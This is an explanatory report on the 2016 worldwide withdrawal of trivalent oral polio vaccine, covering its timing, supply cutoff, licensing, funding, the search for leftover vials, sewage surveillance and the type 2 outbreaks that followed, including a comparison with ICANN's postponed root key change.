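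Manufacturers had already cut production of trivalent vaccine and expanded production of bivalent vaccine. Many immunization officials had doubted that a synchronized switch was possible, but governments had endorsed the April date at the World Health Assembly in May 2015. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues consider SAGE's firm messages crucial in persuading countries to commit. Postponing the switch might have made countries slower to believe the next date.

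Delaying the switch by a year would not have solved the shortage of injected vaccine either. Lewis and colleagues expected that the countries still without it would not get it until the last quarter of 2017. Since GPEI wanted to switch in the low season for polio, meeting the condition on injected vaccine would have meant waiting until April 2018.

A year's delay would still have helped in other ways. Manufacturers could have made more type 2 vaccine for the reserve. Laboratories had found four of the six silent outbreaks by March 2017, and if they had found them as quickly without the switch, health workers could have fought them while children everywhere were still receiving live type 2 vaccine. Congo could have spaced its campaigns properly. But poor campaigns with trivalent vaccine could have seeded further outbreaks, and waiting would not by itself have improved the response in Nigeria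 and Congo, which the evaluators consider decisive.

The case for waiting looks stronger. Even two years of delay would have led to an estimated 250 to 400 cases, compared with more than 3,300 from vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks in the eight years after the switch. Much of this is hindsight, because in October 2015 nobody knew about the silent outbreaks. But GPEI already knew that there would not be enough injected vaccine for every country, which made the outbreak reserve more important. It also knew that manufacturers would stop making the vaccine in that reserve. It could at least have restored the original 750 million doses before letting production end.

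### A postponement on the internet

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain name system (DNS), faced a similar decision in 2017 and chose to wait. The DNS translates names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. Internet providers run many of the servers, called resolvers, that look up these addresses for users. Some resolvers also check that the answers are genuine, using a stored copy of a cryptographic key for the root, the top level of the system. When ICANN changes this key, resolvers that have only the old one can no longer verify answers, and their users may be unable to reach websites.

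ICANN had scheduled the first change of this key for 11 October 2017. Thirteen days before, it announced a delay because recent data showed that a significant number of resolvers were not ready (ICANN, 2017). The data came from a new standard that lets resolvers report which keys they hold. The engineer who began drafting the standard had thought it came too late to affect that year's change, according to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017). *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017) states that about 12,000 addresses had sent reports that September, and that about 5% of the resolvers that check answers had only the old key.

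ICANN studied the reports for months and changed the key on 11 October 2018. *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (ICANN, 2018), published more than two weeks later, says ICANN knew of only a handful of affected resolvers and two internet providers whose outages might have been related to the change.

The delay may have been unnecessary. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) compared the resolvers' reports with measurements from test devices around the world and found that the two pointed to very different outcomes, so the reports were a poor guide to how many users would lose service. By July 2026, before the second change of key, ICANN regarded adoption by more than 95% of reporting resolvers as strong, though it had postponed the first change in 2017 when the share was similar. The second change took place on schedule on 11 October 2026, and some systems were reportedly affected,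 according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

Waiting was much easier for ICANN than for GPEI, because the change of key was planned maintenance and the old key still worked, whereas children were being paralysed while GPEI waited. But ICANN had also prepared for being wrong about readiness. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) explains that the internet community had defined in advance how much disruption would justify returning to the old key. GPEI had no agreed definition of failure, and once manufacturers stopped making type 2 vaccine, it had no quick way to return to the trivalent vaccine.

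## Preparing 155 countries and cutting off the supply

Vaccine manufacturers had to plan for the switch long before they had a firm date. Oral polio vaccine takes 12 to 24 months to produce: 9 to 12 months to make and test the bulk vaccine, then 3 to 12 more to fill the vials, package them and test the finished product. According to *Managing the Planned Cessation of a Global Supply Market* (Rubin, Ottosen and colleagues, 2017), companies had to decide in 2013 how much type 2 vaccine to make for late 2015.

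GPEI started later, as the group responsible for both the injected vaccine and the switch spent its first 12 to 18 months mainly on the injected vaccine. A working group for the switch first met in February 2015, 14 months before the planned date. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agencies running the operation, admit that the slow start caused inefficiency and confused messages.

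### A year's calendar

In April 2015 GPEI sent countries a calendar that divided the work into four phases.

| Phase | When | What countries had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | By June 2015 | Set up national committees, review the current supply, draft a plan |
| Prepare | May–September 2015 | Count all trivalent stock, adjust deliveries, find money, finish the plan |
| | October–November 2015 | Count the stock again, adjust orders, order bivalent vaccine, plan disposal |
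| | December 2015–January 2016 | Receive the last trivalent delivery, move stock to where it is short, begin receiving bivalent vaccine |
| | February–March 2016 | Send clinics their last one to two months' supply of trivalent vaccine |
| Implement | Two to four weeks before the switch | Train health workers, send bivalent vaccine to clinics |
| | One day between 17 April and 1 May 2016 | Stop using trivalent vaccine, remove it from refrigerators, start using bivalent vaccine |
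| Validate | The following two weeks | Check that the old vaccine is gone |

At the World Health Assembly in May 2015, governments committed to the April 2016 date. Their resolution, WHA68.3, also called on countries to license the bivalent vaccine quickly and to introduce the injected one. By the September deadline, 118 of the 155 countries and territories had a national plan with a budget, and by the end of the year 147 did. The other eight still stopped using trivalent vaccine by 12 May 2016, so a late plan did not necessarily delay the switch.

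The two stock counts helped each ministry decide how much trivalent vaccine to order. If it ordered too little, children would go unvaccinated before the switch. If it ordered too much, it would have to destroy the surplus, and someone might use leftover doses after the switch. Suppose a country uses 100,000 doses a month and has 450,000 in stock in mid-October. It needs 650,000 to last until the end of April, so it orders another 200,000. If clinics then use 10% more than expected, the country runs out about two and a half weeks early.

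Kenya and Zimbabwe ran short of trivalent vaccine in the months before the switch, according to a survey of field staff in 11 countries by the Maternal and Child Survival Program, which the US government funded (MCSP 2016). Kenya moved doses between clinics, and Zimbabwe placed an emergency order.

GPEI tested its guidance in week-long planning workshops called dry runs, first in two large states of northern India and then in Tanzania, Mongolia and Cameroon. Health officials, clinic staff, regulators and aid groups worked through the tasks together and visited local clinics. The dry runs showed that GPEI had to set the dates centrally but should let each country decide how to count its stock. Staff found a detailed budgeting tool impractical. Participants kept saying that the switch was much like their everyday work, which reassured officials who had thought it impossible.

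GPEI first planned to give countries six months' notice, starting in October 2015, which would have been too short for many health ministries. By that October, many countries had already approved their immunization budgets for the first half of 2016, according to Shendale, Farrell and colleagues (2017) in *Financial Support to Eligible Countries for the Switch*. Twelve months' notice proved workable, though MCSP's staff in Haiti and Nigeria still found it too short. For the next withdrawal, Shendale and colleagues recommend confirming the date 12 to 18 months ahead, and Rubin and colleagues want manufacturers to know at least two years ahead what GPEI will need. A year was enough in 2016 partly because manufacturers had begun preparing before the date was certain.

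### Turning off the supply

GPEI had no penalties for countries that kept using trivalent vaccine, and for most countries it needed none, because manufacturers reduced production before the switch and then stopped. Patel and Cochi call supply the "lynchpin" of the withdrawal. Few companies were involved. *Considerations for the Full Global Withdrawal of Oral Polio Vaccine* counts 13 makers of bivalent vaccine in August 2016, of which six sold it internationally and seven only at home. About 75 countries bought their vaccine through UNICEF, which could switch all their orders from trivalent to bivalent.

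UNICEF had to keep supplying trivalent vaccine right up to the switch, because GPEI wanted large campaigns just before it. UNICEF asked manufacturers to work at full capacity and store the vaccine until it was needed. Their freezers filled up, and one company temporarily stopped production. Three companies asked UNICEF to guarantee that it would buy the vaccine, but they eventually agreed to carry the risk themselves. In October 2015 UNICEF ordered another 70 million doses to maintain a buffer of about 40 million through the switch. At the end, 64 million of the 1.2 billion doses under contract, or about 5%, were still in manufacturers' warehouses. GPEI offered the companies partial compensation, which four of the five requested.

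The manufacturers had little reason to resist, since they could keep making types 1 and 3 for the bivalent vaccine. Of the five that answered a UNICEF survey, three called the outcome very successful and two somewhat successful. The next withdrawal will leave them with no replacement to sell. Rubin and colleagues warn that some manufacturers may stop production before GPEI is ready, and suggest agreeing early on how to share the losses.

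Cutting off the supply could not force every country to switch. UNICEF expected to meet only about 40% of demand outside China in 2016, and eight countries, including China, India, Brazil and Russia, made their own bivalent vaccine. These countries could presumably have kept making the trivalent vaccine, so the withdrawal there depended on their governments keeping their commitment to stop using it.

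### Licensing the replacement

Cutting off the old vaccine was safe only if countries could legally use the new bivalent one. In June 2015, fewer than 10% of them had approved it for routine use, and almost 80% had not begun the process, according to Decina, Fournier-Caruana and colleagues (2017) in *Regulatory Aspects of Sabin Type 2 Withdrawal From Trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*. The bivalent vaccine had been in use since 2009, but only in campaigns, so its label had to change before routine use.

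Countries then approved it in three ways. Most relied on WHO prequalification, in which WHO reviews the evidence, tests samples and inspects the factory so that countries can accept the vaccine without repeating the work. WHO prequalified the first bivalent vaccines for routine use in August 2015, and the number of approvals rose sharply that month. Another 58 countries normally required their own regulators to assess an application. About 30% of these used a special authorization instead, such as a waiver, and many of these authorizations came in the final months before the switch. Decina and colleagues regard special authorizations as a stopgap because some cover only a limited period or quantity.

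Joint purchasing also helped. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports in *Lessons learned on IPV introduction and the Switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2017) that 98% of countries in the region accepted vaccines bought through its purchasing fund without registering them separately.

Vietnam's regulator was slower because the country required a local trial before introducing any new vaccine, and the first bivalent doses arrived only in April 2016. According to *Experience With Inactivated Polio Vaccine Introduction and the “Switch”*, Vietnam still stopped using trivalent vaccine on the common date, and it began using bivalent vaccine nationwide in early June. Keeping to that date left it without oral vaccine for routine use for a month, at some risk to its children. It planned to later vaccinate those it had missed.

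### Money and public promises

In July 2015 GPEI set aside $23.7 million to help countries carry out the switch. To get the money, a government had to submit a national plan, a budget, and either its first stock count or a timetable for completing it. GPEI would not consider a plan whose switch day fell outside the two-week window, so the money also encouraged countries to switch within it.

GPEI eventually gave $19.4 million to 67 countries, in grants that ranged from $4,000 to $2.23 million and averaged about $289,000. The money paid for things such as training, transport and monitoring, but not for vaccine. In the 62 countries that gave GPEI their total budgets, it paid less than half the cost in 25 and more than 90% in only three. Shendale and colleagues, several of whom worked for the agencies that provided this support, call it critical. It probably was for some poor countries, but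 the other 88 countries and territories switched without it.

The public commitment mattered because governments had reason to wait for each other. Michel Zaffran, who had co-chaired the GPEI group in charge of the switch, told PAHO that Indonesia had hesitated in May 2015 to introduce the injected vaccine. He feared that a refusal from such a large country would lead others to refuse. As he recalled it, the other countries instead said they would go ahead and that Indonesia needed to join them, and it did. Governments in the Americas also had doubts, since they had eliminated polio long before and saw little sense in taking a risk while other regions still had the disease.

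After the Assembly, regional offices kept pressing countries to prepare. In South-East Asia, officials tracked the progress of 11 countries through dashboards and review meetings (Bahl, Hasman and colleagues, 2017, *The Switch From Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*).

GPEI used these measures together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Ending production was probably decisive in countries that had to import their vaccine, while public agreement must have mattered more in countries that made their own.

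### What countries found difficult

PAHO surveyed all 36 countries and territories in the Americas that made the switch. Fifteen reported no obstacles in planning it. Eleven of the other 21 said that other events at the same time had made planning harder. During the switch itself, the most common difficulty was transporting vaccine, which seven countries mentioned.

MCSP's survey found funding problems to be more common. Its staff reported them in five of 11 countries (Malawi, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Zimbabwe), while Shendale and colleagues found them in only four of the 67 countries that GPEI supported. But MCSP asked field staff about any difficulty, whereas Shendale and colleagues counted countries that had to drop or revise activities. Many health workers seem to have managed with money that was short or late. Governments caused part of the delay. GPEI had received only five applications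 by its 13 November 2015 deadline, and Uganda's health ministry was slow to pass funds on to the districts.

Advice on disposal also came late. Immunization programmes were used to discarding needles, empty vials and spoiled or expired vaccine, but now they had to destroy vaccine that still worked, according to Wanyoike, Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues (2017) in *Disposing of Excess Vaccines After the Withdrawal of Oral Polio Vaccine*. GPEI revised its guidance several times, and by the time it finished, some countries had made their own plans and found them hard to change. In five of MCSP's 11 countries, staff reported trouble collecting the old vaccine or uncertainty about how to destroy it.

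Countries destroyed about 100 million doses of trivalent vaccine and received no refund. At UNICEF's average price of 13.7 cents a dose, these were worth about $14 million, less than GPEI gave countries to carry out the switch. Rubin and colleagues value the surplus at about $36 million, including the unused vaccine that manufacturers held. A refund might have encouraged clinics and private doctors to hand in their remaining doses, though promising one too early could also have encouraged countries to order too much.

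GPEI also produced too many documents. Participants in the dry runs complained of being overloaded, and Nigerian staff told MCSP that GPEI's templates changed without notice. In a separate PAHO survey about the injected vaccine, countries said one or two documents would have been less confusing. But in the survey about the switch, 20 of the 36 countries ranked guidelines and supporting documents as the most important help PAHO gave them.

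The work itself had a modest cost in Indonesia, the one country for which a detailed study gives figures. *Resource Needs for the Trivalent Oral Polio to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccine* (Holmes, Abimbola and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Indonesia spent $46,791 at national level, between $9,062 and $34,256 in each province sampled, and between $4,576 and $11,936 in each district sampled. Indonesia has hundreds of districts, so the local work must have cost far more in total than the national work.

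### The price of ending production

When manufacturers stopped making trivalent vaccine, containment rules led them to stop making type 2 vaccine for the outbreak reserve as well. Withdrawing the trivalent vaccine therefore removed the main source of the vaccine needed if the withdrawal went wrong.

The vaccine takes 12 to 24 months to produce, so GPEI could not correct this quickly. Molodecky and Sutter report that GPEI used about 110 million doses of outbreak vaccine in the third year after the switch and about the same in the fourth, although cases rose more than sixfold. Supply recovered only in the fifth year, when health workers used over 400 million doses, including the new, more stable type 2 vaccine. By then the virus had spread widely, and it paralysed more than 1,000 children that year.

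UNICEF's suppliers still held about 360 million doses of type 2 vaccine in bulk at the time of the switch, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to the outbreak reserve. GPEI later restarted production of trivalent vaccine for use against outbreaks, drawing on existing type 2 stock. But that stock was limited, and GPEI needed a supply that could grow with the outbreaks.

Molodecky and Sutter say that applying the containment rules too early also limited GPEI's ability to reverse the switch. For the next withdrawal, they want manufacturers to keep making oral vaccine at the previous rate, so that GPEI can build up its reserve and reverse the withdrawal if necessary. They also want looser containment rules until type 2 virus is gone. This would be expensive, since manufacturers would need a guaranteed buyer and more freezers. Every factory handling live virus could also leak it.

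Returning to trivalent vaccine could also have seeded new outbreaks. There is a stronger case for continuing to make type 2 vaccine only for the outbreak reserve. That would probably have cost much less than maintaining the full trivalent supply, and GPEI could still have refused to sell any country the old vaccine for routine use.

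## Removing the vaccine and checking that it was gone

On its switch day, each country had to remove trivalent vaccine from every refrigerator a health worker might take a vial from. Countries had been giving several hundred million doses a year through several hundred thousand facilities, so some vials were almost certain to remain. Anyone who used one would put live type 2 virus back into the community.

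GPEI asked countries to search for leftover vaccine within two weeks of their switch day. They then had three months to destroy what they had collected or lock it away in a national store.

### How the search worked

GPEI's working group adapted the search partly from the way it already checked vaccination campaigns. Farrell and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Monitors visit every national, regional and district vaccine store, and at least 10% of health facilities. Immunization staff pick the facilities where they think continued use of the old vaccine is most likely.
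2. The monitors remove any trivalent vials they find, opened or not. If they find one in a health facility's refrigerator, they visit another 5% of the facilities in that district, choosing those next in order of risk.
3. If any of these also has a vial, they visit every facility in the district.
4. A national committee, independent of the people who ran the switch, reviews the results. It either accepts that the vaccine is gone or asks for more work.
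5. The government reports the committee's findings to WHO within two weeks of the switch day.

Most countries gave the committee's job to the body that already certified them polio-free. They recruited monitors from UNICEF and WHO offices, health ministries, charities, hospitals and universities. Field staff in Zimbabwe told MCSP they had trouble finding unbiased monitors.

GPEI expected the search to work partly by deterrence, since staff who might be visited had a reason to remove the vaccine from their refrigerators first. It also knew that finding no vaccine in a refrigerator was only indirect evidence that nobody was still giving it to children.

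GPEI's strategic plan had asked for as much reassurance as possible, which would have meant a stricter search, inspecting either every facility or a representative random sample. Two WHO regions had used similar methods to account for stocks of wild poliovirus, and each took about nine years. GPEI judged this too slow and expensive for a vaccine virus, which is less likely than wild virus to start an outbreak. Checking only the stores would have been easier, but children receive vaccine at health facilities, so even a few vials there were more dangerous than vials in stores.

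### What the monitors found

Of the 155 countries and territories, 148 sent WHO detailed results.

| Level | Sites visited | Share visited | Countries where monitors found trivalent vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stores | 272 of 276 | 99% | 13 |
| Regional stores | 3,741 of 3,968 | 94% | 14 |
| District stores | 16,144 of 22,372 | 72% | 30 |
| Health facilities | 143,050 of 595,401 | 24% | 58 |

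Monitors visited more than twice as many health facilities as GPEI had asked for. The scheme required them to visit every district store, but they missed over 6,000. In the 58 countries where they found old vials in health facilities, an average of 8% of the facilities they visited had them, with national figures ranging from 1% to 90%.

They also checked whether the replacement, bivalent vaccine, had arrived. On average across countries, 91% of the facilities visited had it, but in one country only 12% did. Facilities without the new vaccine have a reason to keep the old one.

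Only 21 countries submitted their reports within two weeks of their switch day, as required, partly because some thought everyone's deadline was 15 May, the last day of the global reporting period. WHO had 77 reports by that date and 147 by the end of May. Egypt switched only on 12 May, so it could hardly have reported by the 15th. Seven more reports arrived by early September, but Iraq's was still outstanding because old vaccine in its national store was awaiting destruction.

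A few weeks' delay in the paperwork probably did little harm, but the reliability of the reports was a bigger problem. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of national data varied considerably and that GPEI had limited means of verifying it. GPEI had sent 33 of its own observers to 21 countries.

### What a small sample can miss

Take a district with 100 health facilities, five of which still hold old vials. If monitors visit ten facilities at random, the chance that none of the ten has a vial is

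95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The monitors would therefore miss the problem about 58% of the time. The later steps start only after a find, which limits how much they help. If the first ten visits turn up one facility with vials, four more remain among the 90 unvisited facilities, and another five random visits would miss all four about 79% of the time. Overall, monitors choosing at random would sweep the whole district only about 8% of the time.

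GPEI asked staff to choose the riskiest facilities instead, using clues such as a recent delivery of trivalent vaccine, a large stock, a large population to serve or a history of poor performance. How much this helps depends on how good the clues are. If they give each of the five problem facilities a 50% chance of being among the ten visited, the monitors miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If weaker clues reduce that chance to 30%, the monitors miss all five about 17% of the time.

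Choosing which sites to visit by risk can also work less well than choosing them at random. If a private clinic that still has the old vials is not on the health ministry's list, monitors working from that list will never visit it.

Another drawback is that nobody can use the results to estimate how much vaccine remains elsewhere. If monitors had found vials in 8% of a random sample, about 8% of the other facilities would probably have had them too. When they find vials in 8% of the riskiest facilities, the figure for the rest is probably lower, but no one can calculate it. GPEI accepted this because it wanted to remove as many vials as possible in two weeks. That was reasonable for a first search, but it left the monitors with no direct evidence about more than 450,000 facilities.

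After the independent monitors had finished, PAHO had all 36 countries and territories in the Americas send their regular staff to every vaccine store and vaccination service within three months of the switch. The staff found trivalent vaccine still refrigerated in 50 of 6,132 stores and 220 of 98,253 vaccination services. Monitors visiting a random tenth of those services would have found only about 22 of the 220 on average. Staff also found unlabelled old vaccine outside the refrigerators at 42 sites. Countries in the region destroyed all of the nearly six million leftover doses.

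A complete search was therefore feasible, at least in a region with fairly strong health services, if countries gave up the two-week deadline and let their own staff do most of the work. Staff inspecting their own health service are less independent than outside monitors, but they can reach far more places. For future withdrawals, Farrell and colleagues suggest considering both a minimum number of independent visits and a visit by regular staff to every facility within a set time.

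### Two judgements of the same search

In 2017 Farrell and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agencies running the switch, called the monitoring "efficient and effective". Molodecky and Sutter were more critical in 2024, objecting that most countries checked fewer than 30% of their health facilities, that vaccine in private hands was particularly difficult to collect, and that several countries still had trivalent vaccine more than three months after the switch.

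The two accounts disagree mostly about the standard, since both are consistent with a worldwide figure of 24%. Farrell and colleagues compared that figure with the 10% GPEI had asked for. Molodecky and Sutter wanted to know whether the vaccine was gone, and they want countries to check most, if not all, health facilities in the next withdrawal.

Monitoring was least complete in some of the places where an outbreak was most likely. Molodecky and Sutter report that monitors visited 12% of facilities in Nigeria and Niger and 28% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compared with 100% in Benin and Cameroon. They give no figure for Pakistan.

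Their counts of leftover vials are harder to interpret. They list about 3.6 million vials in Nigeria alone. A vial of oral vaccine usually holds 10 or 20 doses, so this would be at least a third of the roughly 100 million doses that countries destroyed worldwide. The figure probably includes stock that clinics had handed in as instructed, or counts doses instead of vials, so it does not show that Nigerian clinics had overlooked millions of vials.

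The search can fairly be called efficient, since it covered 143,050 facilities within weeks, but calling it effective is harder to defend because the monitors could not tell how much vaccine they had missed. The best evidence of how much they missed came from testing sewage.

### Finding leftover vaccine through sewage

A recently vaccinated child sheds virus almost identical to the vaccine strain. Once a country has stopped using type 2 vaccine, this virus should disappear within a few months. If a laboratory still finds it more than four months after the switch, someone may have used an old vial, and health officials should investigate.

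In September 2016, laboratories detected this kind of virus in sewage from the Indian cities of Hyderabad and Ahmedabad. Investigators then found opened and unopened vials of trivalent vaccine in private clinics and at vaccine retailers, but none in government clinics or stores. India responded by offering private clinics two vials of bivalent vaccine for each old vial, which gave them a reason to hand in vaccine that inspectors did not know about.

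Diop, Asghar and colleagues (2017), in *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2 after Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Type 2*, report that field investigations also found evidence of continued trivalent use outside India, in Pakistan, Afghanistan, Russia, Iraq, Nigeria and Cameroon. Diop and colleagues still considered the withdrawal a success, because type 2 virus was disappearing from most of the world. Laboratories found it in 46 countries in the four months up to the switch, 22 from May to August, eight from September to December, and seven in the first three months of 2017. Six of those seven had used the type 2 outbreak vaccine since the switch. Diop and colleagues traced the virus in the seventh, Afghanistan, to outbreak vaccine used in a neighbouring district of Pakistan.

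These results support the view that leftover vials were not in widespread use, though sewage testing covered only some places. Blake and colleagues analysed sewage from four high-risk countries. For the other 108 countries in their study, they relied on stool samples from children with sudden paralysis, which was nearly always caused by something other than polio. Sewage testing is much more sensitive because each sample combines waste from many people. When countries stopped using trivalent vaccine, 71% of sewage samples in the four countries contained type 2 vaccine virus, compared with 3.9% of the stool samples.

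The outbreak vaccine soon made this test harder to interpret. It contains the same type 2 strain as the trivalent vaccine, so where health workers had recently used it, finding that strain in sewage was no longer a sign of leftover trivalent vaccine. Laboratories therefore lost much of their ability to detect leftover trivalent vaccine in the places with outbreaks, where it was most dangerous.

### The 2019 outbreaks in Pakistan

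In July 2019, more than three years after the switch, laboratories detected a new type 2 outbreak in Pakistan. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Hsu, Rehman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the virus paralysed 22 children that year and another 59 by mid-September 2020. Genetic sequencing revealed that vaccine virus had started five separate outbreaks.

The Pakistani viruses probably came from type 2 vaccine that someone gave a child two or three years after the switch. Pakistan had used outbreak vaccine in 2016, but Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020), in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, report that the genetic evidence suggests those campaigns were not the source. The number of mutations fits this conclusion. At a rate of about 1% a year, virus that had been spreading since 2016 would have differed from the vaccine strain by about 3%, whereas the Pakistani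 viruses differed by 0.7% to 2.0%.

Alleman and colleagues considered two possible sources of the virus. Travellers could have brought it from a country that was using outbreak vaccine, or someone in Pakistan could have used leftover vaccine, either trivalent or from the 2016 outbreak campaigns. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) favours leftover trivalent vaccine, because laboratories repeatedly found virus close to the original vaccine strain in the areas where the outbreaks began. However, it notes that investigators found no evidence that anyone had used trivalent vaccine.

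Molodecky and Sutter reached a similar view by elimination. They estimated when each type 2 outbreak since the switch began and checked whether health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine in the same province, elsewhere in the country or in a neighbouring country. Nearly all the outbreaks coincided with known use, and Pakistan was the exception.

Leftover vaccine is therefore a plausible explanation and probably the best one available. Five separate outbreaks, in areas where virus close to the vaccine strain kept appearing, are easier to explain by local use than by repeated importation. But the evidence that the vaccine was trivalent is weaker, since vaccine left over from the 2016 outbreak campaigns would have released the same type 2 strain. The monitors who searched for trivalent vaccine in the weeks after the switch could not have found outbreak vaccine that arrived later.

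Leftover vaccine may have caused outbreaks partly because people used it so long after the switch. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled its risk as depending on how much people used, how long after the switch they used it and how immune the population was. In their model of imported virus, an unchanged vaccine strain could not begin to spread until about a year after the switch. A vial used in May 2016 would therefore probably have done little harm, but one used in 2018 could have started an outbreak. A clinic that forgot some vaccine in a freezer may have been more dangerous than one that switched a few weeks late.

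Type 2 virus circulated in Pakistan and Afghanistan for about two years and paralysed more than 500 children, around 15% of all type 2 cases since the switch. The virus also spread from Pakistan to Tajikistan, where it paralysed 36 children, and to Ukraine, where it paralysed two. Campaigns against the first outbreaks seeded new ones, so at most the first five of the 15 separate strains that eventually emerged in Pakistan and Afghanistan could have come directly from the original leftover vaccine.

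### How certain the evaluators were

Molodecky and Sutter are inconsistent about how many outbreaks leftover vaccine caused. In their main text, they write that Pakistan's outbreak "may have" started this way and that such cases appear limited. In one row of their annex, they write that only one outbreak can "definitely" be attributed to leftover vaccine, and that it was unlikely to be a major reason the switch failed. In another row, they call leftover vaccine "highly important" and write that it "likely seeded a number" of outbreaks.

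The cautious wording in the main text fits the evidence best. "Definitely" is too strong because investigators found no vial and other sources remain possible. The claim about several outbreaks could still be true. So much type 2 outbreak vaccine was in use in the riskiest places that an outbreak caused by an old trivalent vial would look like all the others. Molodecky and Sutter acknowledge they cannot rule this out, but they name no other country where leftover vaccine is the likelier explanation.

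A more thorough search might have prevented the outbreaks in Pakistan, but only if it had reached the refrigerator where the vaccine was kept. In India, investigators did find the vials, which were privately held, so visiting every government clinic would have missed them. This is a reason to combine inspections with an offer like India's.

### When the vaccine is gone but the virus remains

The search was meant to establish that the vaccine was gone. GPEI had withdrawn it to end the paralysis it caused, and checking whether that paralysis had ended required different evidence.

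Blake and colleagues found that type 2 vaccine virus declined quickly after the switch, but outbreaks still occurred. Within two months, the share of stool samples containing the virus had fallen from 3.9% to 0.16%, and the share of sewage samples from 71% to 13%. By August 2017, however, five outbreaks had paralysed 36 children. All but one came from virus that was already spreading before the switch, which searching refrigerators for leftover vaccine could not have stopped.

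Laboratories checked the same samples for both problems and told them apart by the number of mutations in the virus. If it had few or none, officials had to look for vials or find out where health workers had carried out an outbreak campaign. If it had many, health workers had to vaccinate the children it might reach next. From August 2016, GPEI's laboratories sent every type 2 virus they found for sequencing so that officials would know which response to use.

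Confirming that an outbreak is over also takes much longer than confirming that a clinic has no old vaccine. GPEI gave countries two weeks to report that the vaccine was gone. But type 2 infections so rarely cause paralysis that a few months without cases are weak evidence that the virus has stopped spreading. In Somalia, laboratories kept finding one strain in sewage long after the last known case of paralysis there. Alleman and colleagues treated an outbreak as probably over only after at least 13 months without a detection.

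## Responding to outbreaks after the withdrawal

For about two years, the switch seemed to be working. Blake and colleagues found that in the first 15 months, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed children in only four countries: Nigeria, Pakistan, Syria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each outbreak stayed within one province, and 27 of the 36 cases were in Syria. They took this as support for GPEI's plan to withdraw the other two types later, but warned that health workers had to end the remaining outbreaks before many more children grew up without immunity to type 2.

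Health workers did not manage this. In the third year after the switch, counting each year from May to April, the virus paralysed 84 children in 7 countries. It paralysed 544 in 21 countries in the fourth year and more than 1,000 in 24 countries in the fifth. The number then fell to 758 in the sixth year and 601 in the seventh, in 20 countries each year.

By April 2024, according to Molodecky and Sutter, the virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries. Congo and Nigeria accounted for about 40% of them. GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks, more than ninety times the $19.4 million it gave countries to carry out the switch.

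Vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 318 cases in 15 countries from January 2010 to April 2016. The evaluators calculated their tenfold increase by comparing that total with the total for the eight years after the switch. Because the earlier period was shorter, the yearly average rose less, about eightfold, from roughly 50 cases to roughly 420.

Case counts have since fallen. By mid-November 2025 the count was 448 cases for 2024 and 161 for 2025, though late laboratory results usually add to the most recent figures. Even the incomplete figure for 2025 is about three times the yearly average before the switch. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Polio Eradication in Africa*, reports that WHO noted "encouraging progress" on the continent in the first half of 2026. GPEI's *Global OPV Stockpile Strategy 2026-2029* sets a target of eliminating vaccine-derived type 2 virus by the end of 2029.

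### How fighting one outbreak could start another

Health workers had to fight type 2 outbreaks with the same live strain that GPEI had just withdrawn. Each campaign could therefore start another outbreak, which would require more live vaccine.

Whether this process dies out or grows depends on how many new outbreaks the response to one outbreak seeds on average. If the number is below one, each round of outbreaks is smaller than the last. If it is above one, each round is larger. Suppose that GPEI starts with eight outbreaks (the numbers are invented):

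| Round of outbreaks | Each response seeds 0.5 on average | Each response seeds 1.5 on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 2 | 18 |
| Fourth | 1 | 27 |

The number was bound to rise after the switch, even if health workers did their job equally well every year, because the vaccine virus met more susceptible children each time. *Risk factors for the spread of vaccine-derived type 2 polioviruses* (Cooper, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2022) estimated that live vaccine had made a median of 87% of children under five across Africa immune to type 2 polio in early 2016, but only 14% by early 2020. By then the injected vaccine had protected about 35%, but only against paralysis.

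In *The risk of type 2 oral polio vaccine use in post-cessation outbreak response*, McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and colleagues (2017) simulated a vaccination campaign in north-western Nigeria and warned that responses could seed outbreaks that need further responses. At about the same time, Blake and colleagues found no evidence that outbreak vaccine had yet started an outbreak with sustained spread and paralysis. Both findings could be right, because McCarthy and colleagues were describing a future risk, and laboratories usually find a new outbreak only six months or more after the vaccine dose that started it.

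By late 2019, the cascade of outbreaks had begun. In *Evolving epidemiology of poliovirus serotype 2*, Macklin, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020) used the number of mutations in each virus to estimate when its outbreak started, then checked whether health workers had run a vaccination campaign in the area at that time.

Researchers counted 41 outbreaks between May 2016 and November 2019: six in the first year after the switch, five in the second, ten in the third and 20 in the first half of the fourth. Vaccination campaigns against earlier outbreaks could explain 27 of the 41. Some of the virus had crossed borders. Angola had seven outbreaks and the Central African Republic six, all consistent with virus from vaccine used in neighbouring Congo.

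These figures allow a rough estimate of the seeding number. Nearly all the campaigns that could have seeded the 27 outbreaks were responses to the 21 outbreaks that emerged in the first three years, which gives about 1.3 new outbreaks for each one fought. The true number was probably above one. The estimate may be too high, because a campaign at the right place and time wasn't necessarily the source, and health workers also ran a few campaigns against viruses that never caused an outbreak. It may be too low, because laboratories had not yet found every outbreak that those campaigns would seed.

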